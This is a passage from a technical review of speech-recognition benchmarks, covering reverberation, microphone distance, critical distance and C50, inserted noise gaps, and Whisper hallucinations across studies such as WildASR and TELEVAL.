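V is the room's volume in cubic metres, and A is its total absorption, the surface area multiplied by the share of sound energy the surfaces absorb. The example room has a volume of 90 cubic metres and a surface area of 126 square metres, so its surfaces must absorb 29% of the energy for an RT60 of 0.4 seconds, 14% for 0.8 seconds and 7% for 1.6 seconds. The 93% in step 4 corresponds to 14% absorption, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude. The tester can raise the RT60 by making the walls less absorbent, without moving the talker or the microphone.

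The basic method models an empty, box-shaped room with perfectly flat surfaces and a talker who radiates sound equally in all directions. How well such rooms represent real ones is a separate question.

### The critical distance

Near the talker, the direct sound is stronger than the reflections, and far away the reflections are stronger. The two have equal energy at the critical distance, which follows from Sabine's formula.

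The direct sound spreads out over a growing sphere. If the talker emits a power W, and c is the speed of sound, the energy per cubic metre at distance d is

direct = W / (4π · c · d²)

The reflected sound, in the simplest theory, fills the room evenly. It builds up until the surfaces absorb energy as fast as the talker supplies it. They absorb a quarter of c times the energy density times A, and setting this equal to W gives

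reflected = 4W / (c · A)

The two are equal when d² = A / (16π). W and c have dropped out, so the result doesn't depend on how loudly the person talks. Replacing A with 0.161 · V / RT60 gives the critical distance:

d_c ≈ 0.057 · √(V / RT60)

The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) at any other distance is then

DRR = 20 log₁₀ (d_c / d) dB

In a living room of 50 cubic metres with an RT60 of 0.5 seconds, the critical distance is about 0.6 metres, so even someone sitting at the same table as the device is beyond it. The critical distance is somewhat longer for people who face the microphone, because a voice is stronger in front of the mouth than behind the head.

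WildASR needs a much larger room to put the microphone 16 metres from the talker. Tay and colleagues do not give the room's dimensions or its fixed RT60, so any calculation has to assume both. A hall 16 metres long, 10 wide and 5 high has a volume of 800 cubic metres. With an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, its critical distance is 1.8 metres, and the DRR is −7 dB at 4 metres, −13 dB at 8 metres and −19 dB at 16 metres. Even the shortest of WildASR's three distances would be more than twice the critical distance.

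These figures slightly overstate the effect of distance, because in large rooms the reflected sound also gets weaker farther from the source. The true DRR at 16 metres is probably a few decibels higher.

### One factor or two

The critical distance depends on the RT60, so a change in reverberation time also changes the DRR. If the RT60 rises from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds while the talker stays in place, the critical distance halves and the DRR falls by 6 dB. Doubling the talker's distance from the microphone also lowers the DRR by 6 dB.

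Tay and colleagues distinguish far-field audio, which has a low DRR, from reverberation, which depends on how much sound the room absorbs. However, only the DRR can be varied on its own, by moving the talker, because changing the RT60 changes both the room's decay and the DRR.

The overlap might suggest that the two tests measure one thing under two names, but the early-to-late ratio, C50, shows otherwise, because it counts early reflections together with the direct sound. If reverberation fades at a constant rate, the share of the reflected energy that arrives after those 50 milliseconds is

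L = 10^(−0.3 / RT60)

and

C50 = 10 log₁₀ ((D + 1 − L) / L)

where D is the DRR expressed as a plain ratio of energies. For the hall of 800 cubic metres this gives:

| RT60 | Distance | DRR | C50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 4 m | −4 dB | 8.4 dB |
| 0.8 s | 4 m | −7 dB | 2.7 dB |
| 1.6 s | 4 m | −10 dB | −1.6 dB |
| 0.8 s | 8 m | −13 dB | 1.7 dB |
| 0.8 s | 16 m | −19 dB | 1.5 dB |

Raising the RT60 from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds lowers the DRR by 6 dB and C50 by 10 dB. Moving the talker from 4 to 16 metres away lowers the DRR by 12 dB but C50 by only about 1 dB. Far beyond the critical distance, almost all the sound reaching the microphone is reflections, and the split between early and late reflections depends on the RT60 rather than the talker's distance. A recogniser that mostly suffers from late reverberation should therefore do nearly as well at 16 metres as at 4, while one that needs clear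 direct sound should do much worse.

A tester can vary the decay alone by moving the talker closer to the microphone as the RT60 rises. In this hall, distances of 4, 2.8 and 2 metres at RT60s of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds all give a DRR of −4 dB, while C50 still falls from 8.4 to 0.6 dB. RT60 alone does not fully describe how severe the reverberation is. At 0.8 seconds, the DRR in the hall is +5 dB for a talker 1 metre away and −7 dB for one 4 metres away. Tay and colleagues do not state the distance in their reverberation test, so a reader cannot tell which of these situations it resembles.

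Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025) use C50 itself as the severity scale in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, a study of models that turn damaged speech into cleaner speech. They cite earlier research in which C50 tracked perceived quality and recognition accuracy more closely than reverberation time and other standard measures did.

They changed C50 by rescaling part of each recorded RIR, which no room simulator does. They took 88 RIRs from the Aachen Impulse Response collection, recorded in six types of room, split each one 50 milliseconds in, and multiplied the late part by a gain g while leaving the early part alone. This lowers C50 by 20 log₁₀ g dB, so an RIR with a C50 of 5 dB needs a gain of about 3.2 to reach −5 dB. They used thirteen target levels from −5 to 25 dB. For the clean reference, they kept the same RIR and reduced its tail until C50 was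 50 dB, which preserves the early reflections that help listeners.

Severity varies over 30 dB, but the early reflections and the decay rate of the tail stay the same, and therefore so does the usual estimate of the RT60. A simulator cannot do this by making the walls harder. The drawback is that the harsher RIRs are unnatural. With a gain of 3.2, the reflections suddenly become 10 dB stronger 50 milliseconds after the direct sound, which does not happen in an ordinary room.

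Amar and colleagues measured how much each layer's response in three enhancement networks changed from its response to the reference as C50 fell. In MUSE and MP-SENet, the later layers were more sensitive. For Demucs, they report the opposite pattern in the abstract but a similar trend in the introduction, so its behaviour is unclear. An untrained copy of MUSE showed almost no difference between layers, which suggests that training produces the pattern. The study shows that C50 is a practical scale, but it did not count recognition errors, so the evidence that C50 predicts them better than RT60 comes from the earlier work.

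### Three meanings of "far-field"

Benchmarks use "far-field" for quite different operations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VocalBench*, a test of spoken-dialogue models, describe distant speech as weaker and poorer in high frequencies. They simulate it with a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above a chosen cut-off, and report results for a cut-off of 400 Hz. Reverberation is a separate condition, so the far-field clips contain no reflections.

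Distant speech loses some high frequencies because carpets and curtains absorb them well and people do not always face the microphone. Air removes little, around 2 dB at 8,000 Hz over 16 metres in ordinary indoor conditions. A 400 Hz cut-off removes far more, and the result resembles speech heard through a thick wall more than speech heard across a room. Most of what distinguishes one vowel or consonant from another lies above 400 Hz, and an ordinary telephone line carries speech up to about 3,400 Hz.

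*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken-dialogue models in Chinese, uses the image-source method to simulate a talker 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres from the microphone. It treats low-pass filtering as a separate condition with its own name. The distances are typical of homes and meeting rooms, and they suit a test of microphone distance well because the range includes the critical distance of many rooms. In the hall of 800 cubic metres, C50 falls by about 7 dB between 1 and 5 metres, compared with 1 dB between WildASR's distances of 4 and 16 metres.

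In TELEVAL, the severity of reverberation at a given distance varies with the room. Li and colleagues draw each room's dimensions at random, from 6 by 4 by 3 metres up to 20 by 16 by 6, so volumes range from 72 to 1,920 cubic metres. At equal distance and RT60, the DRR is 14 dB higher in the largest room than in the smallest, which equals the change from moving from 1 to 5 metres in one room. Averaging over many rooms evens this out only if every distance gets a similar mix of rooms. The microphone is near the centre, and the corners of the smallest rooms are only about 3.6 metres from the centre, so the talker cannot stand 5 metres away in them. The clips at 5 metres must therefore come from larger rooms on average, where reflections are weaker relative to the direct sound, and this probably hides part of the effect of distance.

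| Benchmark | How it makes far-field clips | Reflections in the clip | Reverberation as a separate condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VocalBench | Low-pass filter, 400 Hz in the reported results | No | Yes, 3 s in the reported results |
| TELEVAL | Simulated room, 1 to 5 m | Yes | Yes, 0.1 to 3 s |
| WildASR | Simulated room, 4 to 16 m | Yes | Yes, 0.4 to 1.6 s |

A system can therefore do badly on VocalBench's far-field condition and well on WildASR's without contradiction. VocalBench's condition is more a test of muffled audio, and it is closer to TELEVAL's low-pass condition than to the distance tests in TELEVAL or WildASR. TELEVAL and WildASR both vary microphone distance, but only TELEVAL's two longest distances fall within WildASR's range, and neither paper reports the RT60 of its distance test.

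The reverberation conditions are easier to compare because all three benchmarks set an RT60. Two of TELEVAL's five values (0.5 and 1 second) fall within WildASR's range. Li and colleagues go down to 0.1 seconds, which in their largest rooms would require walls that absorb almost all sound, as in a foam-lined recording studio.

The size of the performance drop cannot be compared across benchmarks in any of these cases. WildASR counts transcription errors, whereas the other two score a model's answers, and a model can answer a question correctly after mishearing several words of it. It is safer to compare whether a particular system gets worse at all under reflections, and whether the same systems are the fragile ones in WildASR and TELEVAL, provided that both tested them. To compare more than that, benchmark builders would need to publish the DRR and C50 of each clip, which a simulator can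 compute without extra recording.

### What WildASR found

Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on read sentences and conversation in four languages. On the clean recordings, average error rates were between 4.1% and 7.8% for reading and between 14.6% and 19.9% for conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each condition added to the word error rate for English and to the character error rate for the other languages.

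| Language | Conversation, reverberation | Conversation, distance | Reading, reverberation | Reading, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Chinese | 11.1 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Korean | 27.0 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

On conversational speech, reverberation did more damage than distance in all four languages, by 2.6 to 11.6 points. Both sets of clips continue for the same 2.5 seconds or so after the speech ends, so the length of that tail cannot explain the difference, although it may inflate both figures. The larger effect of reverberation fits the calculation for the hall, in which a longer RT60 considerably raises the share of late reverberation and increasing the distance beyond 4 metres hardly raises it. On read speech, distance did more damage in English and Korean, and reverberation did more in Chinese and Japanese.

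Each figure combines the three severity levels, which makes it hard to tell what caused the worse performance. It is unclear whether errors rose steadily from 4 to 16 metres or were already high at 4. For reverberation, Tay and colleagues plot errors against severity for one system, Qwen2-Audio, in English and Chinese.

The averages also hide large differences between systems. Tay and colleagues publish results for each system on read speech, where Deepgram's Nova 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio account for most of the increase in error rate. The other five systems are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Transcribe, ElevenLabs' Scribe V1 and Whisper large-v3. The next table gives the added points on read speech, computed from the published error rates because two of the increases printed for Qwen2-Audio do not match them.

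| Recogniser and condition | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2, reverberation | 25.0 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 24.3 |
| Nova 2, distance | 65.0 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, reverberation | 3.7 | 2.0 | 35.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, distance | 3.1 | 1.0 | 29.3 | 44.3 |
| Mean of the other five, reverberation | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Mean of the other five, distance | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

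On average, neither factor added more than 5.5 points for the other five systems in any language, even though the test includes a 16-metre distance and an RT60 of 1.6 seconds. Individual systems sometimes lost more. In Japanese, reverberation added 9.9 points for Scribe V1 and 6.7 for GPT-4o Transcribe. For read Korean, reverberation added slightly more than distance on average across these five (2.2 points against 1.7), so distance is no longer the worse factor. In English, distance remains the worse factor, but the gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.

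Nova 2's English error rate on the far-field clips was 71%, pooled across distances of 4, 8 and 16 metres. The rate could be about 71% at each distance, which would make the system useless across a meeting room. It could also be 13% at 4 metres and 100% at 8 and 16, which would happen if the system returned nothing for the more distant clips. In that case, it would work fairly well across a meeting room.

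Quieter audio at longer distances could contribute to such a collapse, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because clipping also raised Nova 2's English error rate, to 60.4%, even though the clipped recordings had their loudness restored. The system seems fragile in English under several kinds of damage. Without counts of deleted and inserted words at each distance, the cause remains unclear.

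Reverberation and distance barely affected Qwen2-Audio in Chinese and English, but they raised its error rates in Japanese and Korean by 29 to 44 points. The simulated rooms had the same settings in all four languages. On clean speech, its error rates in Japanese (10.9%) and Korean (12.7%) were already the highest of the seven systems, which suggests that it was weaker in these languages. A recogniser can often infer a blurred syllable from the surrounding words, but only if it handles the language well. If this explains the difference, Qwen2-Audio's results in English under these conditions are a poor guide to its results in Japanese.

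### Reverberation tests on Whisper

Two smaller studies tested Whisper with reverberation alone, and they illustrate how much results can differ for reasons unrelated to the room. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) pairs clean LibriSpeech sentences with reverberant copies. The test has 1,600 pairs, with one room per sentence and no added noise. Goswami describes the RIRs as measured in some places and simulated in others, but they come from the RIR-Mega collection, which is simulated according to its title.

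| Whisper model | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, reverberant | Added points | Character error rate, clean | Character error rate, reverberant | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 54.88% | 70.38% | 15.50 | 3.72% | 7.52% | 3.80 |
| base | 46.50% | 57.94% | 11.44 | 3.08% | 4.88% | 1.80 |
| small | 35.88% | 43.31% | 7.44 | 2.05% | 3.04% | 0.99 |
| medium | 30.06% | 36.00% | 5.94 | 1.90% | 2.38% | 0.48 |
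| large-v3 | 29.00% | 31.31% | 2.31 | 3.07% | 4.51% | 1.44 |

Goswami concludes that larger models are less sensitive to reverberation. The word errors that reverberation adds do fall steadily with model size, but the clean word error rates cannot be right. A wrong word contains at least one wrong character, and an English word with its space is typically five or six characters long. A character error rate of 2.05% therefore allows a word error rate of about 12% at most, unless nearly every mistake splits or joins words, but the table gives 35.88%. The two rates probably come from differently prepared texts, for example if the script removed punctuation for only one of the calculations. Subtracting the clean rate from the reverberant one may cancel some of this error, but there is no way to know how much.

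The character error rates look more plausible, and they give a different order. By that measure, reverberation harmed the medium model least, followed by the small model and then large-v3. It harmed the tiny model most by either measure. This evidence leaves it uncertain whether size helps beyond the small model.

In an earlier paper, *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), Goswami again combined LibriSpeech with RIR-Mega and ran Whisper small on 1,500 clean sentences and one reverberant copy of each. The word error rate rose from 5.20% to 7.70%, a paired increase of 2.50 points (interval 2.06 to 2.98). This is about a third of the 7.44-point increase reported for the same model in Whisper-RIR-Mega. Since the speech and rooms come from the same two collections, the difference is more likely due to scoring than to acoustics, and the lower figure is more trustworthy.

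Goswami spread the sentences of Whisper-RIR-Mega evenly over rooms with short and long reverberation times, and the software can group the results by RT60 or DRR. But each sentence is paired with only one room, so the groups contain different sentences and the comparison is a form of slicing. To isolate the effect of RT60, a tester would convolve every sentence with several RIRs, as Tay and colleagues do, or at least compare how much the error rate rises from each sentence's clean version instead of comparing raw error rates.

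WildASR also tested Whisper large-v3, and the model's error rate on read English rose from 4.2% to 6.8%. That 2.6-point rise is close to the 2.31-point rise in Whisper-RIR-Mega. The match is probably a coincidence, because one of the figures comes from faulty word scoring and the two tests use different sentences and rooms.

### Recognising voices in reverberant rooms

Reverberation can affect systems that recognise who is speaking as well as those that recognise words. Loweimi, Qian and colleagues (*Speaker Retrieval in the Wild*, 2025) built a system that searches an archive for recordings of a given person. They used the 12,594 videos from 1948 to 1979 in the Northern Ireland part of the BBC Rewind archive. The system turns each voice into a list of numbers called an embedding, then ranks the files by how similar their embeddings are to the target speaker's.

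Loweimi and colleagues compared four embedding models (x-vector, ECAPA-TDNN and two sizes of TitaNet) on clean audio and under several distortions, including reverberation in simulated and real rooms. They report that the models differed in their strengths and weaknesses, so results for one embedding model may not apply to another, just as Nova 2's results in WildASR do not apply to Gemini.

The design of these models plausibly makes them sensitive to room acoustics. An x-vector summarises a recording by the average and spread of its features over time. Reverberation fills the pauses and smooths the rapid changes between sounds, which would shift both statistics even when the voice is the same. If the archive file comes from an echoing hall and the query from a quiet studio, part of the difference between their embeddings would reflect the rooms. A paired test would separate the effect of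 the room from that of the voice.

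## Noise inserted between stretches of speech

When people pause, the microphone keeps recording background noise such as a fan or traffic. A noise gap imitates such a pause. The tester cuts an utterance into pieces and inserts a short stretch of noise between them. The clip gets longer, but every word is still there and no noise covers it, so a recogniser that ignored the gaps would do as well as on the original clean recording.

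Background noise overlaps the words and, if it is loud enough, makes them unintelligible. It can also cause recognisers to invent text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, which compares nine recognisers, uses two other treatments. Silence insertion adds one stretch of digital silence at a random position, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% of the utterance's length. Masking replaces parts of the recording with silence, which deletes words.

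| Treatment | Length of the clip | Words | Best result a recogniser could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Unchanged | Partly covered | Depends on the noise level |
| Noise gap | Longer | Intact | Same as on the clean clip |
| Inserted silence | Longer | Intact, though a cut may split one | About the same as on the clean clip |
| Masking | Unchanged | Some missing | Worse, unless it guesses the missing words |

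Masking removes acoustic information but inserted silence does not, although the nine-recogniser study describes both as doing so. The recogniser itself therefore causes nearly all the errors added by inserting silence.

### What WildASR inserts

Tay and colleagues insert three or five gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds each, about as long as ordinary pauses between phrases. The four combinations add 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 seconds to a clip.

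They do not state how loud the noise is relative to the speech, which frequencies it contains or how they chose the cut points. Noise "between contiguous speech fragments" could mean noise at natural pauses, at any boundary between words or at evenly spaced points.

The cut points matter most for short clips. Five gaps inside a two-second reply divide it into six pieces of about a third of a second each, roughly one word. One conversational clip in WildASR consists of the words "ah yeah", which have only one boundary between them, so at least two of the clip's three gaps must fall inside a word or outside the speech. Inserted noise also takes up a larger share of short clips. Two seconds of it makes up half of the resulting clip for a two-second reply, and a sixth for a ten-second read sentence.

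### Large losses in conversation, small ones in reading

The table gives the average error rates of the seven recognisers, as word error rates for English and character error rates for the other languages. The added points were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Language | Conversation, clean | Conversation, noise gaps | Added points | Reading, clean | Reading, noise gaps | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
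| English | 19.9% | 87.6% | 67.7 | 4.1% | 6.7% | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 24.9% | 10.3 | 7.8% | 13.2% | 5.4 |
| Japanese | 19.7% | 138.7% | 118.9 | 5.1% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| Korean | 19.5% | 140.5% | 121.0 | 5.9% | 12.8% | 6.8 |

In Japanese and Korean conversation, the recognisers on average made more errors than there were characters to transcribe, so they must have inserted at least 39 characters for every 100 they had to transcribe.

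In Tay and colleagues' results, noise gaps were the most damaging change for conversational speech in English, Japanese and Korean, but not in Chinese. In Chinese they added 10.3 points, compared with 22.7 from clipping, 11.1 from reverberation and 10.4 from the GSM codec. Tay and colleagues nonetheless call noise gaps the most damaging change for conversational speech, citing the increases in English and Chinese. On read speech, noise gaps were not the worst change in any language.

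They break the results down by both system and language only for read speech. The next table shows how many points noise gaps added there.

| Recogniser | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe V1 | 7.7 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.0 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 27.3 |
| Nova 2 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
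| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Scribe V1 and Qwen2-Audio account for two-thirds of the average increase in English, five-sixths of it in Korean and a little over half in Chinese and Japanese. Without them, the average increase is 1.2 points in English and 1.6 in Korean.

Scribe V1 and Nova 2 have opposite weaknesses. In read English, distance from the microphone added 65 points for Nova 2 and 1.9 for Scribe V1, while noise gaps added 2.2 points for Nova 2 and 7.7 for Scribe V1. A system's performance in an echoing room therefore does not predict how it will handle noise in pauses.

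The published results for conversation give one error rate per system, merged over the four languages, so they do not show which systems failed in which language. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate with noise gaps was 61.2%. The average for all seven systems is 97.9%, so the other six must average about 104%. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the smallest losses on read English and Korean, so even a system that handles gaps in read sentences well did badly on conversation. Boson AI's public release cannot be used to separate the results by language, since it covers only English and seems to lack the conversational clips.

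### Stopping too early

Tay and colleagues say that the gaps stress a system's endpointing, the step that decides when the talker has finished. A voice assistant needs this step to know when to reply. If it mistakes the first gap for the end of the utterance, it misses every word after that gap.

They did not test this explanation, and their results fit it poorly. Lost words alone cannot raise an error rate above 100%. Early stopping should also raise the error rate about as much for long sentences as for short replies, because with three evenly spaced gaps, a system that stops at the first gap loses three-quarters of the words, however long the clip is. Since noise gaps added only 2.5 points in read English, early stopping can have cut off no more than about 3% of those clips on average. It might be more common in conversation, where it could cause part of the increase in English. But a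 detector that relies on loudness would be less likely to stop at noise than at silence.

### Text written over non-speech

Another candidate is invented text, which several studies show Whisper produces when nobody is speaking. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, motivated the noise gaps in WildASR. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and that 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for people with speech impairments such as aphasia, especially when the recordings had long stretches without speech.

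This links pauses with hallucination but does not show that pauses cause it, because people with aphasia also speak differently between their pauses. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful hallucinations on the same aphasia recordings, although it repeated text in a loop on ten of them. Deleting every piece of text timed at less than 50 milliseconds removed the loops. Real words are rarely that short, which suggests that the looped text did not correspond to any speech.

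In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) changed the recordings themselves. They first gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 recordings without speech, and it output words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, which suggests the model had learned them from video captions.

They then took 80 sentences that Whisper transcribes correctly, averaging ten seconds, and added non-speech sound before the sentence, after it or on both sides. The share of clips with hallucinations grew with the length of each added stretch:

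| Length of each added stretch | Clips with a detected hallucination |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3% |
| 10 s | 11.9% |
| 20 s | 27.8% |
| 30 s | 44.5% |

The detector counts only loops and phrases from a list of those that models often invent, so these rates are minimums. Replacing the sound with silence lowered the overall rate only from 21.1% to 17.1%. The errors can therefore occur without noise, although noise changes their type. With silence, two-thirds of the affected transcripts contained a phrase from the list, while with sound, four-fifths contained a loop.

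When Barański and colleagues repeated the test with new sounds, they detected hallucinations in only 21.3% of the clips, but the word error rate was 104.8%. If Whisper got the other clips nearly right, it made about five errors per spoken word in the affected ones. They then ran a voice-activity detector, a program that finds the stretches with speech, and gave Whisper only those stretches. The error rate fell to 8.0% with the Silero detector and to 68.3% with WebRTC. The speech was the same, so the drop is good evidence that the added sound caused most of the errors.

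Wang and colleagues compared decoder types on 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds. Word error rate cannot be calculated for these clips because it is divided by the number of words spoken, which is zero. The usual measure is the share of clips for which the recogniser writes anything, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains. Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 99.97% of the clips, and a CTC model did so for 13.52%. Whisper's rate is much higher than the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues measured, but they ignored outputs without letters or digits and used a wider mixture of sounds. Most of the invented transcripts were also trivial. Whisper wrote only "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens (words or word pieces).

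They also traced part of the problem to the decoder. Each layer of Whisper's decoder has twenty self-attention heads, which relate the next token to the preceding text. Disabling three of the twenty lowered the hallucination rate to 24.10% but raised the error rate on clean audiobook speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Retraining only these heads, on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts, lowered the hallucination rate to 15.51% and left the clean error rate at 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way produced a model that output almost no text for noise but had a 100% error rate on speech, the same as a model that never outputs text.

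This is strong evidence that the text patterns the decoder has learned contribute to the inventions, because the encoder stayed the same throughout. But Wang and colleagues did not test noise inserted between stretches of speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), which covers two Whisper versions and two languages, also reports a trade-off, in which adjusting Whisper's internal activations without retraining reduced hallucinations but lost some accuracy on speech.

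Frame-by-frame recognisers seem to fail differently. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last encoder block in a CTC model and in a transducer. The output changed for almost every utterance, but it was garbled or repetitive, and judges found no fluent invented text in the 354 outputs. The test shows how such models fail when they lose their connection to the audio, but natural failures may have other causes.

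The non-speech studies explain why a decoder might write text during a gap, but not why it would do so as often as WildASR's conversational results imply. With one second of added sound, the closest setting to WildASR's, Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations in only 0.3% of clips. This agrees with Whisper's small loss of 1.3 points on read English in WildASR. The conversational clips differ in that they are short and have noise within the speech instead of at its ends, and either difference could matter.

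### Silence and masking in nine recognisers

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* suggests that recognisers built on a large language model do not fill gaps the most, although they might be expected to if decoders fill gaps from what they have learned about text. The paper compares one CTC model with no language model, three sizes of Whisper and five recognisers with a large language model as decoder. The speech came from Common Voice and from Fair-Speech, a set in which Americans of different backgrounds read the same prompts.

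Inserted silence barely affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, two of the three families with language-model decoders. For Whisper and IBM's Granite, the error rate rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. A strong language model alone therefore does not make a recogniser invent text during pauses. Reverberation did the least harm. At a reverberation time of one second, it added 0.3 points to the error rate of the larger Qwen3-ASR model and 0.6 to that of Whisper large-v3.

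Masking was the harshest treatment. The next table shows the results on Fair-Speech with 30% of the audio silenced. Repetition is the share of inserted words that were part of loops.

| Recogniser | Clean | Masked | Added points | Inserted words | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 (CTC) | 32.2% | 58.9% | 26.7 | not stated | under 2% |
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 57.8% | 46.3 | 51,797 | 86% |
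| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 36.8% | 29.0 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.7% | 33.9% | 29.2 | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 6.6% | 35.8% | 29.2 | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite 2B | 9.0% | 43.4% | 34.4 | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Granite 8B | 8.0% | 38.4% | 30.4 | 10,187 | 49–57% |

If people speak throughout a clip, silencing 30% of it removes about 30% of the words. Five of the seven systems lost between 26 and 31 points, close to the loss expected from the missing words alone. Whisper small lost 16 points more, and its loops are the obvious reason.

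The researchers argue that audio compression determines how robust a recogniser is. Qwen3-ASR passes its audio to the language model with little compression, Canary-Qwen compresses it more, and Granite compresses it most, through a narrow bottleneck. The share of loops does rise in that order. The researchers also cite the final error rates, but these partly reflect each system's accuracy before masking, and masking worsened the results of Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen by the same 29.2 points. The three families also differ in their training data, which the researchers acknowledge as a confound. Compression is a plausible cause of the loops, but a comparison of three families cannot establish it.

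The study mainly tests whether degradation widens the differences between groups of speakers, measured as the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. On clean speech, all nine systems had their highest error rates for Black American speakers. Recognisers with language-model decoders did not have consistently larger gaps between ethnic groups. Their ratios ran from 2.28 to 3.68, compared with 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper.

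Heavy masking reduced the ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates for every system, mostly because adding the same number of points to both rates lowers their ratio. Without masking, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had error rates of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers, a ratio of 3. If masking adds 29 points to both rates, the ratio falls to 1.2 while the gap stays at 5.7 points.

The most striking result came from inserting 25% silence, which raised the ratio of Whisper small's error rates between accent groups from 3.23 to 15.0. Its error rate for African accents rose more than fourfold, to about 85%, while the rate for Canadian accents hardly moved. But the African-accent group has only 51 utterances. If they average about ten words each, as in the study's Indian-accent group, the increase amounts to roughly 330 extra errors in 510 words. The study allowed Whisper up to 440 tokens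 per transcript, so the whole effect could come from a single clip on which the model kept repeating text. The increase in the ratio almost disappeared with more silence, as one would also expect if a few clips were responsible.

With 75% silence, Whisper large-v3's error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents and rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. Two or three long loops could account for the rise. The results show that silence can trigger very large failures in Whisper, but they are weak evidence that it systematically raises error rates for speakers with a particular accent.

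Noise produced a more consistent pattern for one model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on 511 utterances with Indian accents, and from 5.8% to 7.4% on 1,193 utterances from US speakers. On clean speech, it had been the fairest of the nine models across accents.

### Windows and short clips

Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time, and Barański and colleagues noticed that hallucinations became much more frequent in clips longer than this. They suspect the cause is the extra rules Whisper uses to join one window to the next. This cannot explain much in WildASR, where clips with noise gaps average 8.6 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the language.

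Commercial services may divide audio in other ways. A service that cuts a recording wherever it finds no speech would split a conversational reply with five gaps into fragments of about a word each. When Tay and colleagues tested the seven systems on separate recordings of fewer than six words, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9% even in English. Cutting at the gaps would therefore be a plausible cause of a collapse in accuracy on conversation, but nobody has published how these services treat the gaps.

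The same number of errors also raises the error rate more on a short clip than on a long one. Six invented words add 24 points for a 25-word sentence and 120 points for a five-word reply. WildASR's read English sentences seem to be about five times as long as its conversational clips, so if noise gaps caused the same number of errors per clip in both, the 2.5-point increase on read speech would become about 12.5 points on conversation. The actual increase was 67.7 points. On this estimate, clip length accounts for only about 10 of the 65 points that separate conversation from reading, and the recognisers made roughly five times as many extra errors per conversational clip as per read sentence.

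A few runaway transcripts could account for the added errors. The English conversational part has about 300 utterances in four versions, or 7,200 words for each system at six words per utterance. Tay and colleagues allow up to 2,048 tokens of output, perhaps 1,500 words, so one loop that ran to the limit would add 21 points to a system's error rate. About 23 such loops among the 8,400 transcripts from all seven systems would produce the entire average increase. Some systems, including Whisper, have lower limits and would need more loops. A voice assistant's designer would need to know whether the increase comes from moderate errors in typical transcripts or very long errors in a few, and the averages cannot show this.

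### An experiment to separate the explanations

WildASR changes the number and length of the gaps but always uses the same filler and places it between pieces of speech. A follow-up could vary three things independently:

- **Filler:** digital silence, quiet steady noise, and steady noise as loud as the speech.
- **Position:** before the speech, after it, between two words, or inside a word.
- **Added time:** 0.5, 2, 8 or 25 seconds.

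Crossing these factors gives 48 conditions. Each clip would contain one block of filler, and a small additional test would divide the same two seconds of filler among one, three or five gaps. The speech would come from conversational replies of about two seconds, read sentences of about ten seconds, and two-second excerpts from those sentences. The excerpts separate the effect of a short clip from that of casual speech. Adding 25 seconds of filler takes the read sentences past Whisper's 30-second window but leaves the replies inside it.

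The tester would count substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, with randomness off and the same limit on output for every system where the software allows it. The explanations then predict different results:

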